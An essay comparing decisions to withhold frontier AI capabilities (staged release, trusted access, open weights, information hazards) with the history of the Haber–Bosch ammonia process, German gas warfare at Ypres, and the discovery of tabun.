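# The Haber process and nuclear physics as precedents for withholding frontier AI capabilities

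## The dual-use dilemma and what can be withheld

The dual-use dilemma arises when people cannot share a discovery for its benefits without also making harm easier. The Haber process, which makes ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air, supplies both fertiliser and explosives. Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, releases energy for both power stations and bombs. An artificial intelligence (AI) model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who want to exploit them. Whoever makes such a discovery first can publish it, keep it secret, or share it with a chosen few. Publishing it gives it to some people who will misuse it, while keeping it secret deprives everyone else of the benefits and sometimes of the means to defend themselves.

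Knowledge, material or technology is dual-use when it has both civilian and harmful or military uses, as much of ordinary industry does. During the world wars, German makers of wind-up toys used their skill with small clockwork motors to make shell fuzes, but nobody thinks they should have kept clockwork secret. Dual use becomes a dilemma when the harm is serious enough, and the knowledge scarce enough, that withholding it might make a difference.

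Governments at first dealt with dual use mainly by controlling goods, since export controls can stop a machine or a material at the border. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article on synthetic biology, describes how concern later shifted from technologies to research, using a 2004 US policy report on biotechnology and terrorism as its example. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* also describes the dilemma in terms of knowledge. People face it when they must choose whether to pursue a project that will probably create new scientific knowledge or spread existing knowledge, and others might misuse the result. The article gives the example of the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of them doubted whether they should take part.

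Arguments over the dilemma tend to confuse a discovery with the decision to publish it and the decision to build a weapon with it. Discoverers cannot choose whether a discovery has two uses, since uranium atoms split the same way for a power company as for an army. The decision to build weapons usually belongs to a government with money and factories, and the people who order it may have had no part in the research. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* draws a similar line between the original researchers and the individuals, groups or governments that later repurpose their work. Researchers can most often control publication. Withholding a paper may delay a government that lacks the knowledge, but it has no effect on one that already has it and has decided to build.

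### Models, weights and capabilities

The first thing an AI developer can publish or withhold is a trained model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. Claude, from the US company Anthropic, and GPT, from its rival OpenAI, are families of such models. Training gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful text, correct answers and working programs. Producing the weights takes a great deal of money and computing power, but copying them is no harder than copying any other large file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run and alter the model.

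One set of weights holds many capabilities because training on a wide range of material builds general skills that many tasks share. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) notes that people can adapt a language model to correct grammar and translate, or to write phishing messages and spam. Dangerous skills can develop from the same general training. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a restricted model named Claude Mythos Preview, attributes the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws to its general strength in coding and reasoning. The harmful part is therefore hard to remove. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding how the code can fail, and a model without that understanding would be worse at programming.

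### What a developer can hold back

A developer can withhold the whole model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview when it gave access only to selected defenders of important software. A less restrictive option is to withhold only the weights and let customers pay to use the model through the developer's servers.

Developers can also withhold one capability of a model that they otherwise release. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. The weights still contain the withheld capability, so the developer has to train the model to refuse or put filters around it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes such safeguards,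 which block most cybersecurity work on the company's generally available models. They also stop some harmless coding requests, and Anthropic was still trying to reduce the number.

Sometimes the dangerous item is a finding, which may be only a few pages of mathematics. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings. They also withheld the method, since a reader who knows it may be able to repeat the discovery. Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) set out attacks on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

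Training methods raise the same issue. Solaiman lists the technical paper, the training code and the configuration settings among the components that make a model easier to replicate, and notes that developers withhold them because of competition and intellectual property as well as misuse. Since either commercial or safety concerns could lead a company to stop publishing its methods, an outsider who sees only that it has stopped cannot tell which is the reason.

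### The grades of release

Solaiman places releases on a gradient with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data and all other components. For misuse, the levels differ mainly in who can access the model and what the developer can do after release.

| Grade | Who can use the model | What the developer can do about misuse |
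|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Change or stop any use, barring theft or a leak |
| Trusted access | Vetted users, such as defenders of critical software | Choose the users, monitor them and end their access |
| Hosted release | Customers in general, through the developer's servers | Monitor, restrict or end use |
| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads the weights | Very little, since existing copies remain |

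Developers still use models at the internal grade. Anthropic reported that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding and for generating data while the public had no access. Withholding a model from the public can therefore widen the developer's advantage over everyone else, whatever the developer's motive.

Trusted access has become common in cybersecurity, where defenders need the same skills as attackers. Anthropic's programme has three tiers, and vetted security teams apply for the one that suits their work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* describes a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. Vetting still depends on users' discretion. A developer cannot fully monitor whether people share their passwords or screens, as Solaiman points out, and vetted users who hold the weights themselves can pass on the file.

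Developers can also move through the grades over time in a staged release, pausing between steps to look for misuse and prepare defences. The plan fails if the weights leak early. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, began with hosted access in 2022 and meant to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began.

Many developers tie these decisions to a capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous ability at which they commit to strengthening safeguards or holding a model back. OpenAI placed limits on Astra after judging that the model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Setting a threshold determines when a developer should act but doesn't ensure that adequate safeguards exist. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that a general release of its strongest cyber capabilities would need safeguards that, to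 its knowledge, no developer had built.

Open weights differ from every other grade because the developer cannot take them back. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, explain that a developer can stop further downloads but cannot revoke existing copies, does not by default see how people use them, and cannot prevent users from training away the model's safeguards. Since a developer that waits can still publish later, this is a good argument for caution in doubtful cases. It is a weak one for permanent secrecy, because withholding the weights also withholds their benefits. Kapoor and colleagues credit open weights with wider scientific research, more competition and outside scrutiny, and with letting people other than the developer decide what a model may do. Hospitals and banks can also run an open model on their own machines without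 sending private data elsewhere.

Access depends on more than a model's grade of release. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes making a system available from giving people the resources and ease of use needed to use it. A simple interface can put a model within reach of malicious users with few computer skills, whether the weights are open or closed. A hosted chatbot may therefore reach more would-be wrongdoers than a file of weights that takes an engineer to run.

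At present, the developer usually chooses the grade. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would change this by having regulators administer the tiers and sort users by purpose, from learning to frontier work. The proposal addresses Solaiman's worry that closed systems let a few rich companies both hold the technology and make the rules for it.

### When information is the hazard

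A secret can leak without anyone handing over a document. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Among the several forms it distinguishes, a data hazard comes from specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without such details. The idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be all the guidance a well-prepared physicist needs, and rivals can learn from a successful demonstration that the attempt is worth making. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which piece of already public knowledge is especially dangerous.

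Clumsy concealment can itself create an attention hazard, because an adversary who notices it will infer that the secret is valuable. The cryptography statement of December 2026 shows how hard this is to avoid. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the data, but they had to say something if they wanted other organisations to replace the weak systems, and every capable rival learned from the statement that there were weaknesses to find. The two companies evidently judged the warning to be worth that risk. They brought forward the replacement of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

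The value of keeping a secret depends on what outsiders can already do. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could do with existing tools and knowledge. If a model repeats a poison recipe that is in any library, the marginal risk is small, however dangerous the poison. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse that critics had attributed to open models and found that past studies mostly failed to measure marginal risk. In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk of automated detection of software flaws to be low. Two years later Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, so we cannot assume that their judgment holds for newer models. Assessing marginal risk one release at a time can also miss a gradual increase, because each of ten successive developers can truthfully say that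 its model adds little to the one before, even though the ten steps together may add a great deal.

Lead time is the period before others reach the same capability independently. Two laboratories separately found cryptographic weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that neither could have counted on years of sole possession. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a similar point from sceptics about Claude Mythos Preview, who note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and launched without catastrophe. This could mean that the lead was short or that the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared, and the benchmark scores do not show which. More research does not always lengthen a lead. Bostrom argues that if a country can keep only about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level secret, inventing new generations faster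 may only hurry both sides towards more destructive ones.

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by doing or from someone who has it. A novice who has read a manual on welding pipes will still make joints that leak. The scarcity of such skill long protected software too, because many flaws survived for years when only a few experts knew how to find them. In its Glasswing announcement, Anthropic reported that AI models had sharply reduced the expertise required. If so, a file of model weights now contains some of the skill that only specialists used to have.

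A physical bottleneck is a scarce material or plant that anyone would need to turn the knowledge into a weapon. A government that knows how a fission bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium. The nearest equivalent for a large model is computing hardware, and Solaiman notes that ordinary personal computers are unlikely to run the most powerful systems. This bottleneck is weaker than the nuclear one because anyone with the weights can rent the hardware from a cloud company.

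Assessing any attempt at withholding requires knowing what people withheld, who withheld it, for how long, and what the delay achieved. People may withhold a material, a blueprint, a model or merely the news that something works. Who withholds it matters because scientists, companies and governments have different powers to enforce silence and different reasons to want it. The delay ends when rivals obtain the knowledge, which may happen well before anyone publishes it. What the delay achieved is the hardest to establish, because it requires judging what rivals would have done with earlier access, what defenders did with the time, and which benefits other people went without.

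## Ammonia synthesis and explosives

Until 1914 the supply of fixed nitrogen, which is nitrogen combined with other elements, limited both the world's harvests and its production of explosives. Most crops and all makers of modern explosives need fixed nitrogen and cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up 78 per cent of the air. More than half of the fixed nitrogen on the market came from sodium nitrate, or saltpetre, which companies mined in the desert of northern Chile. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015) reports that saltpetre made up two-thirds of the world's nitrogen fertiliser. *Nitrate Production in Latin America*, from 1914-1918-online, reports that the explosives industry took about a fifth of Chile's nitrate exports before the war. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned of a food crisis once the deposits ran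 out, though estimates of when that would happen ranged from twenty years to more than a century.

Fritz Haber, a chemist at the technical university in Karlsruhe, overcame the bottleneck in 1909 with an apparatus that made ammonia continuously from nitrogen and hydrogen. Carl Bosch, a chemist and metallurgist at the German dye company BASF, then scaled it up for factory production. Chemists call the method the Haber–Bosch process.

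### The reaction

One molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen make two of ammonia (N2 + 3H2 → 2NH3). The reaction also runs backwards, so a mixture of the three gases settles at an equilibrium, where ammonia breaks up as fast as it forms.

Pressure and temperature determine how much ammonia the mixture contains at equilibrium. The reaction turns four molecules of gas into two, so higher pressure favours ammonia. As long as ammonia is only a small part of the gas, its share rises roughly in proportion to the pressure. The reaction also gives off heat, about 92 kilojoules for every 28 grams of nitrogen, so heating the mixture favours the reverse reaction. A cold, compressed mixture would contain the most ammonia at equilibrium, but it hardly reacts because the two atoms of a nitrogen molecule are bound too tightly to separate often at low temperatures. A hot mixture reacts quickly but leaves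 little ammonia. A catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, lets nitrogen react at a lower temperature, where more ammonia remains at equilibrium. It brings the gases to equilibrium sooner but does not shift the equilibrium.

Haber's first measurements were discouraging. At 1,000°C and ordinary pressure, with an iron catalyst, he found 0.005 per cent ammonia. His rival Walther Nernst, who had run his own experiments under pressure, argued publicly that even this was too high. Johnson (2022), in *Making Ammonia*, shows that Haber already knew higher pressure would increase the yield but had avoided it as too difficult, and took it up only after Nernst's criticism. Haber then calculated that 200 atmospheres and 600°C would give about 8 per cent ammonia.

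Haber's English assistant, Robert Le Rossignol, built the steel apparatus, which stood less than a metre high. The compressed gases passed over the catalyst and then through a cooler, where the ammonia liquefied and ran off. A pump recirculated the remaining nitrogen and hydrogen with fresh gas, so a yield of a few per cent on each pass was enough. The hot outgoing gas warmed the incoming gas. In *Award ceremony speech*, given when Haber received the Nobel Prize, Ekstrand (1920) reported that the method made about 250 grams of ammonia an hour per litre of catalyst space with iron as the catalyst. The rare metals osmium and uranium were more effective catalysts.

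### From Karlsruhe to Oppau

BASF had signed contracts with Haber in March 1908, and on 2 July 1909 he showed its staff the apparatus. A bolt failed, and the repairs took so long that Bosch went home before the ammonia began to drip, but his colleague Alwin Mittasch stayed and saw it.

The company still had to find a catalyst it could buy by the ton, since the world's supply of osmium was only a few dozen kilograms. Mittasch's laboratory ran more than two thousand tests before settling on iron with small additions of other substances. The steel was a worse problem. The first large reaction tubes burst after about 80 hours because hot hydrogen under pressure seeped into the walls and removed the carbon that gave the steel its strength. In February 1911 Bosch put a lining of soft, almost carbon-free iron inside a strong steel shell and had small holes drilled in the shell so that hydrogen leaking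 through the lining could escape before it did damage. Oppau, the first full-size plant, opened near BASF's main works at Ludwigshafen on 9 September 1913 and made 20 tons of ammonia a day. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932), Bosch recalled about 25 years of high-pressure work that had occupied hundreds of scientists. A chemist who had studied every detail of Haber's bench apparatus would have known very little of what those scientists learned.

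BASF deliberately withheld some details of the synthesis. When Haber wanted to lecture on his results in March 1910, the company negotiated over the text for weeks and then had the printed version shortened. Haber described the high pressure and the osmium catalyst but left out the new iron and alumina catalyst, the one that mattered for factory production. Johnson dates the full technical paper by Haber and Le Rossignol to 1909, but it did not appear until 1913, after BASF had its patents. BASF's motive was commercial throughout. The company had guarded what Bostrom calls the data, but the lecture still revealed the idea, that the synthesis worked. This was the most useful fact, and newspapers and trade journals reported it.

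### Fertiliser or explosive

Up to the point where liquid ammonia leaves the plant, nothing distinguishes a fertiliser works from a munitions works. At Oppau BASF turned the ammonia into ammonium sulphate, a solid that farmers spread on fields. The route to explosives needs a second plant. There, ammonia mixed with air passes over a catalyst, at first platinum, and burns to nitric oxide:

4NH3 + 5O2 → 4NO + 6H2O

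The nitric oxide reacts with more oxygen to form nitrogen dioxide, which dissolves in water to make dilute nitric acid. Makers of explosives concentrate the acid and use it to treat chemicals from coal tar, such as toluene, which becomes TNT. Ammonium nitrate, made from ammonia and nitric acid, is both a good fertiliser and an ingredient of shells, so the uses overlap even here.

The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had developed the oxidation step by 1902, and from 1908 a works in the Ruhr used it on ammonia from coke ovens. Its product could not compete with Chilean nitrate in peacetime, but a government that wanted to turn ammonia into weapons had a known method. It needed money, a suitable catalyst and some months for construction.

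### The wartime conversion

In 1913 Germany consumed about 222,500 tons of fixed nitrogen. Chilean nitrate supplied 116,000 tons, ammonia from gasworks 92,000, and the Haber–Bosch process, then only a few months old, 4,000. The cyanamide process, developed in Germany by Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro, supplied another 6,000. In this process, calcium carbide, made from coal and lime in an electric furnace, absorbs nitrogen at high temperature to form calcium cyanamide. Farmers could spread the calcium cyanamide directly, or factories could treat it with steam to release ammonia.

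The German army had planned for a quick victory over France. When its advance failed at the Marne in September 1914, the army faced a long war that required at least 12,000 tons of explosives a month, about twenty times the peacetime output. In November alone, explosives makers needed 20,000 tons of sodium nitrate. The army had found slightly more than that in Antwerp, where the retreating Belgians had abandoned it, but this was only about a month's supply. On 8 December the Royal Navy destroyed a German squadron near the Falkland Islands, and after that no nitrate reached Germany directly from Chile. According to 1914-1918-online, Germany's share of Chile's exports was 33 per cent in 1913 and zero from 1915 onwards.

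Chemists recognised the danger before the generals did. Emil Fischer, who reviewed the nitrogen supply for the government's raw materials office, recommended on 1 October 1914 that it expand the Haber–Bosch process and convert the ammonia to nitric acid. Bosch went to Berlin, where he had to explain to senior officers how explosives were made, and in October he promised that BASF would supply acid by the spring. Mittasch had recently found iron-based catalysts that could replace platinum, which Germany had bought from Russia. A contract followed in January 1915, with a state subsidy of six million marks for a large increase in ammonia production. Haber, who turned to gas warfare soon afterwards, negotiated it for the government. BASF began making concentrated nitric acid in May 1915, about seven months after Bosch's promise.

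Output grew quickly. According to the German patent office, DPMA, Oppau was making 40 tons of ammonia a day after its first year and nearly 250 by early 1917. French aircraft bombed the plant in May 1915, so BASF built a second one at Leuna in central Germany, again with state money. Leuna's first tank wagons left in April 1917, and the plant reached 400 tons a day. At the end of the war the two plants together made 650 tons a day, more than thirty times what Oppau had made when it opened.

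The rival cyanamide process grew almost as fast. The treasury commissioned new works in March 1915, and German cyanamide production rose from roughly 30,000 tons in 1914 to an annual rate of nearly 600,000. Cyanamide was about one-fifth nitrogen by the 1913 figures, so 600,000 tons would have contained about 120,000 tons of nitrogen. Johnson puts Haber–Bosch output in 1917/18 at 105,000 tons of nitrogen, about 40 per cent of the German total. Cyanamide production reached its peak rate only near the end of the war, so its average contribution was smaller, but the two processes clearly supplied nitrogen on the same order of magnitude. Cyanamide may have mattered more for explosives. In 1918 the dye company Hoechst made 375 tons of nitric acid a day, largely from ammonia made from cyanamide but partly from Oppau's ammonia, while BASF made 140 tons. Travis concludes that munitions production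 relied heavily on the cyanamide works for much of the war.

### Whether munitions were a motive from the start

BASF's scramble in the autumn of 1914 is evidence in a dispute about why it built the process. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, Sutton, Galloway and colleagues, 2008) argues that better munitions supplies were a central motive for industrial ammonia, one that Haber left out of his Nobel lecture. The military use was no secret. Ostwald wrote in a newspaper in 1903 that a power able to close Chile's few harbours could leave its opponent almost incapable of fighting. In the same year Haber described the explosives industry as the largest consumer of nitrate after farming, and he mentioned it again in the 1910 lecture. BASF was studying how to oxidise ammonia to nitric acid by 1912 or 1913, but as a dye company it also had peaceful uses for the acid.

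Haber's letters suggest that national defence was not his reason for working on ammonia synthesis. When an Austrian company asked him in 1903 about making ammonia from its elements, he replied that coke ovens already produced ammonia cheaply, and then asked Ostwald whether he would like to take the job. Haber would hardly have offered the work to someone else if he had thought his country's defence depended on it. Johnson concludes from the correspondence that Haber was interested in physical chemistry and industrial technique, and that money also attracted him. The contract promised him 10 per cent of the profits. Haber told his Nobel audience in 1920 that "practical uses were not the principal purpose of my investigations", but he had every reason to play down weapons by then, so the 1903 letter is better evidence of his motives.

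BASF's corporate history page, *1914*, gives a simpler account, in which synthetic ammonia was meant to feed a growing population and the government diverted it to explosives once ammunition ran short. BASF has a reputation to protect, but its conduct at the time is consistent with this account. Its Oppau works made fertiliser and had no plant for concentrated nitric acid when the war broke out, and at the end of August 1914 Bosch was still telling Haber that he expected no great expansion soon. Everyone concerned knew that explosives were part of the market, but there is little sign that anyone at BASF designed the business around them.

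### Did synthetic ammonia prolong the war?

1914-1918-online repeats the view that without synthetic nitrogen Germany would have run short of munitions and lost the war by 1915. Erisman and colleagues likewise credit Haber's discovery with preventing what might have been a swift Allied victory.

The dates don't fit this claim well if it refers to the Haber–Bosch process alone. BASF supplied no concentrated nitric acid for the first nine months of the war. In the first winter the army depended on stocks, the nitrate from Antwerp and acid from other companies. Hoechst was already producing 150 tons of acid a day at the start of the war, increasingly from cyanamide ammonia. If synthetic nitrogen saved Germany from defeat in 1915, it did so mostly through Frank and Caro's cyanamide process.

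The case that the Haber–Bosch process lengthened the war is stronger for the war's last two years. From August 1916 a new high command demanded that industry double or even triple its production of weapons, and Leuna supplied much of the extra nitrogen. Without BASF's process, the government would presumably have built more cyanamide works. These used simpler equipment but far more electricity, and power shortages were already holding back the existing works. The government could also have taken more nitrogen from farmers, but more people would have gone hungry. Nitrogen fixation as a whole very probably lengthened the war, since Germany could not have fought for four years on one month's captured nitrate. But nobody can work out from production figures how many months the Haber–Bosch process added.

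### Lives fed and lives lost

Erisman and colleagues produced the best-known assessment of the benefits and harms of the Haber–Bosch process. They estimate that nitrogen from the process fed 48 per cent of the world's population in 2008 and had supported about 4 billion births since 1908, or 42 per cent of all births in that time. A hectare of farmland fed 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. To isolate nitrogen's contribution, they compared the actual population with the number that farms could have sustained without the process, assuming that other improvements would have raised productivity by 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000.

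The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. Farmers adopted better seed, irrigation and machinery over the same decades, and Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) describes how hard it is to separate their effects. Even so, it finds that published estimates cluster between 40 and 50 per cent. It also gives reasons to doubt that manure or nitrogen-fixing crops such as beans could have filled the gap. Manure mostly recycles nitrogen already in the soil, and beans yielded less than half as much as cereals in nineteenth-century Europe. The estimate is therefore a reasonably solid measure of how many people now depend on the process, but a poorer count of lives saved. Without the process, many of the 4 billion would never have been born, rather than starved, and people in rich countries use much of their nitrogen to produce more meat than they need.

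The same article also links the Haber process to between 100 and 150 million deaths in armed conflict during the twentieth century. It cites Matthew White's online historical atlas for this figure and makes no comparison with a world in which armies got their nitrogen elsewhere. Such a comparison is needed because the Allies made their explosives with nitrate from Chile during the First World War, when Britain raised its production of powder and explosives from 50,000 tons in 1914 to more than 1.86 million in 1917. A total for armed conflict therefore includes German soldiers killed by British shells made without the Haber process, as well as people who were not killed by explosives at all.

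The figure for people fed estimates the difference the process made, while the figure for deaths is closer to a count of everyone who died in wars since the process was invented. Subtracting one from the other is therefore not meaningful. The death figure does show that armies everywhere came to rely on synthetic nitrogen, so the process had a part in most later wars, though nobody has measured how large a part. Erisman and colleagues leave open how beneficial the consequences have been on balance. They also note that agriculture used about 100 million tons of Haber–Bosch nitrogen in 2005, while people ate only 17 million tons in their food, and that much of the rest pollutes water and air.

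### BASF's refusal to license

After the war BASF had the only proven process and declined to license it. Travis (2021), in *First Steps*, writes that the company wanted it as a bargaining tool in international deals and as a way to control the world market in nitrogen fertiliser. France was an exception. Bosch saved the Oppau and Leuna plants from the victors at the Versailles peace talks, but heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process* reports that he had to let the French use the ammonia patent.

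The Americans tried to copy the German process. Oppau lay in the French zone of occupation, and in 1919 US officers visited the plant, where they were not always welcome. They made useful observations and obtained samples of the catalyst, probably in secret. The samples went to the Fixed Nitrogen Research Laboratory in Washington, which the US government had set up in March 1919 under the army's Nitrate Division. There the chemist Alfred Larson developed a similar catalyst, no doubt helped by the samples and the German patents. The laboratory solved most of the chemical and technical problems in a little over five years. From 1924 it gave its results to any company that asked, and its model plant made three tons a day.

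That was a small plant compared with Oppau. The American companies that adopted the design sold ammonia for refrigeration or used it to make other chemicals, because plants of that size could not make fertiliser cheaply enough. They were also in no hurry, because the United States had plenty of ammonia from coke ovens, cyanamide from the Canadian side of Niagara Falls, and nitrate from Chile.

European chemists did better with their own designs. Luigi Casale, an Italian who had worked in Nernst's laboratory in Berlin in 1912 and 1913, took up ammonia synthesis around 1917 and had a working process by 1920. He ran it at up to 850 atmospheres, about four times BASF's pressure. This raised the yield per pass to 15 to 18 per cent, against 5 to 8 for Haber–Bosch, and allowed smaller equipment and a less active catalyst. Casale also solved Bosch's problem with the steel differently, by leading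 the cold incoming gas along the inside of the outer shell, which kept the shell cool enough to be made of ordinary steel. In France, Georges Claude went to 1,000 atmospheres and sent the gas through a row of converters without recirculating it, but the converters needed special steels and gave trouble. Giacomo Fauser in Italy and the company Brunner, Mond in Britain developed other processes. The British had also sent a mission to inspect chemical factories in the occupied zone, and its 1919 report gave the output of Oppau and Leuna.

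BASF would not sell licences, but from 1921 Casale's company did, along with the converters and compressors to go with them, first to Japan and then across Europe. The American chemical company Du Pont went to court over the Casale process and secured the rights in 1927. Travis judges that BASF's bid for world leadership itself produced the imitators. *Nitrogenous Fertilisers in Germany* (Strotmann, 2021) records that the industry had an international nitrogen cartel by 1930. BASF therefore ended up sharing the market it had hoped to control.

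BASF had a lead of about seven years, from Oppau's opening to Casale's first working process, and more than four of those years were years of war. Secrecy accounts for only part of that lead. The Allies could buy nitrate throughout the war and had less reason to hurry. Every newcomer also had to master compressors, hot hydrogen and steel for itself, whereas a model's weights can be copied in full from one computer to another. The patents, visits and samples shortened the newcomers' work but did not replace it, as the American experience shows.

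### What suppressing the 1909 result would have saved and cost

If Haber had dismantled his apparatus in July 1909 and told nobody, he might have delayed industrial ammonia synthesis, but he could not have prevented it permanently. Other chemists were close. He and Le Rossignol had published their measurements of the equilibrium under pressure in 1908, and anyone could extend them to 200 atmospheres. Nernst was working with a competing company, Griesheim-Elektron. The French chemist Henri Le Châtelier had patented a similar process in 1901 and stopped only because his equipment exploded. A delay was possible because BASF still had high hopes in early 1909 of making nitrogen compounds with electric arcs, and Haber's demonstration changed its mind. Oppau opened only eleven months before the war, so a delay of even two years would have left Germany with no ammonia plant in August 1914 and no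 experienced staff to build Leuna.

Such a delay might have shortened the war, for the reasons given above, and would have reduced harvests only slightly at first, because synthetic nitrogen made most of its difference to them in the second half of the century. This is the strongest argument for suppression, but it relies on hindsight, because nobody in 1909 knew when a war would come or who would be fighting.

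The loss from a long delay would have grown with the world's population, though it would probably have stayed below the full 48 per cent, since there were other ways of fixing nitrogen. Ekstrand gave their relative costs for making calcium nitrate in 1920 as 100 for the Norwegian electric arc, 103 for Haber's process and 117 for cyanamide. Haber's process was by far the cheapest for making ammonia itself, and the only one of the three that did not depend on cheap hydroelectric power. Countries without such power would therefore have suffered most from its absence. Armies would have used the cyanamide process, as Germany's did.

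Keeping the result out of the journals would have achieved even less. BASF partly did this until 1913, but it didn't hinder the German army because a German company already had the knowledge. To keep ammonia out of German shells, Haber would have had to keep the result from BASF, which was about to use it to make fertiliser.

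## Chlorine gas and nerve agents

The gas that the German army released at Ypres in Belgium in April 1915 was chlorine, which German companies already produced in bulk for bleach and dyes. Making chlorine takes neither nitrogen nor ammonia, though popular accounts sometimes imply that the gas came from Haber's ammonia process. The ammonia process and the gas attack were Haber's two best-known projects, and Germany's chemical industry was big enough to supply both.

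Haber came to poison gas through work on wartime shortages. According to 1914-1918-online, deadlock in the trenches and a lack of saltpetre led the army to look for both substitute materials and new weapons in the autumn of 1914. *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* (Friedrich and James, 2017) describes how Haber's Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry in Berlin first sought to save or replace scarce materials such as toluene, then worked on tear gases. One project was a shell filling that would act as both irritant and propellant. On 17 December 1914 an experiment with it exploded, killing the chemist Otto Sackur and blowing off the right hand of Haber's deputy, Gerhard Just. The institute did little work on explosives after that, and within months Haber had redirected it to poison gas.

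### Ypres, 22 April 1915

The German army had already tried irritants twice without success. *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) reports that the British and Indian troops who came under the first attack, in October 1914, did not notice it. In January 1915 the Germans fired tear gas at the Russians in weather so cold that the liquid did not evaporate. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, now wanted something lethal. Haber suggested chlorine, which is heavier than air and sinks into trenches. He preferred to fire it in shells, but the army needed to save ammunition, so he proposed releasing it from cylinders and letting the wind carry it.

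Haber joined the staff of the new gas units and pressed the army to appoint scientists, including meteorologists, as officers. A trial release on 2 April injured him. The army called off seven attempts because of the wind before it blew towards the French lines late in the afternoon of 22 April. The units then opened 5,730 cylinders along about six kilometres of front, releasing 150 tons of chlorine. The French reservists and North African soldiers opposite had no protection, and most fled. The Germans advanced two and a half miles by nightfall but could not exploit the gap, partly because the high command had doubted the weapon and kept too few reserves ready.

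Nobody knows how many people the gas killed that day. Hughes (2015), in the *Independent*, gave 5,000 dead and 10,000 injured. Friedrich and James give about 1,000 dead and 5,000 injured, while Jones puts the dead at between 800 and 1,400 and calls the 5,000 figure an exaggeration that the Allies spread as propaganda. The lower figures are better supported. German reports from the captured trenches mention few bodies, and although German officers may have wanted to play the deaths down, they had walked over the ground. Estimates of gas deaths in the whole war differ even more, from 18,000 (Jones) to 90,000 (a 1937 count cited by Friedrich and James).

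### Why silence would not have helped

No decision about publishing could have prevented the gas attack at Ypres, because it depended on no new discovery. Haber told Allied investigators after the war that chemists had made and studied all the war's important toxic substances before 1914. Gas warfare was also a familiar idea. Governments had outlawed it at The Hague in 1899 and 1907, but Germany, France and Britain all researched chemical weapons before the war anyway. The plan for the attack even leaked beforehand, when at least two German soldiers deserted to the French with detailed information and simple gas masks. The Allies expected little harm because earlier chemical weapons had been ineffective.

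A shortage of factories and, for a while, some reluctance to break the Hague agreements held gas warfare back. The Germans believed that the Allies made too few chemicals to retaliate with gas. Britain took five months to do so, at Loos on 25 September 1915. France, which had bought its liquid chlorine from Germany before the war, did not release its first gas cloud until February 1916.

Mustard gas shows more clearly how little secrecy could have done. The German army first used it on the night of 12 July 1917. British officers recovered unexploded shells, analysed the contents and compared the results with the entry in Beilstein, a standard handbook of organic chemistry. They had identified it by 16 July, four days after the attack. The British had tested the same substance in 1916 and rejected it as not deadly enough. Yet the French took until July 1918 to start manufacturing it, a delay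 of about a year, which is roughly what Haber had expected. He had advised General Ludendorff in 1917 that mustard gas made sense only if Germany could win the war within a year.

Defensive research was also hard to separate from offensive research. By 1917 Haber's institute had about 1,500 staff in ten departments. Some developed masks and filters, others looked for new poisons, and the institute tested the masks against the poisons. Its toxicologists also promoted a measure that multiplied a gas's concentration by the time it took to kill, which later helped to set civilian limits for hazardous substances.

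### The secret of tabun

Nerve agents, which disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles, did begin with a new discovery, which a government kept secret. On 23 December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist looking for pesticides at Leverkusen, spilled a drop of a compound he had just made. His pupils shrank, his head ached and he had trouble breathing. He worked for I.G. Farben, the combine that BASF had joined in 1925. According to *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, a 2025 review, an ordinance of 1935 obliged the company to report the event to the War Office. Lockwood, who has written a history of insects as weapons, says the rule covered every invention with military potential. Schrader's compound became known as tabun, and his team found the more toxic sarin two years later.

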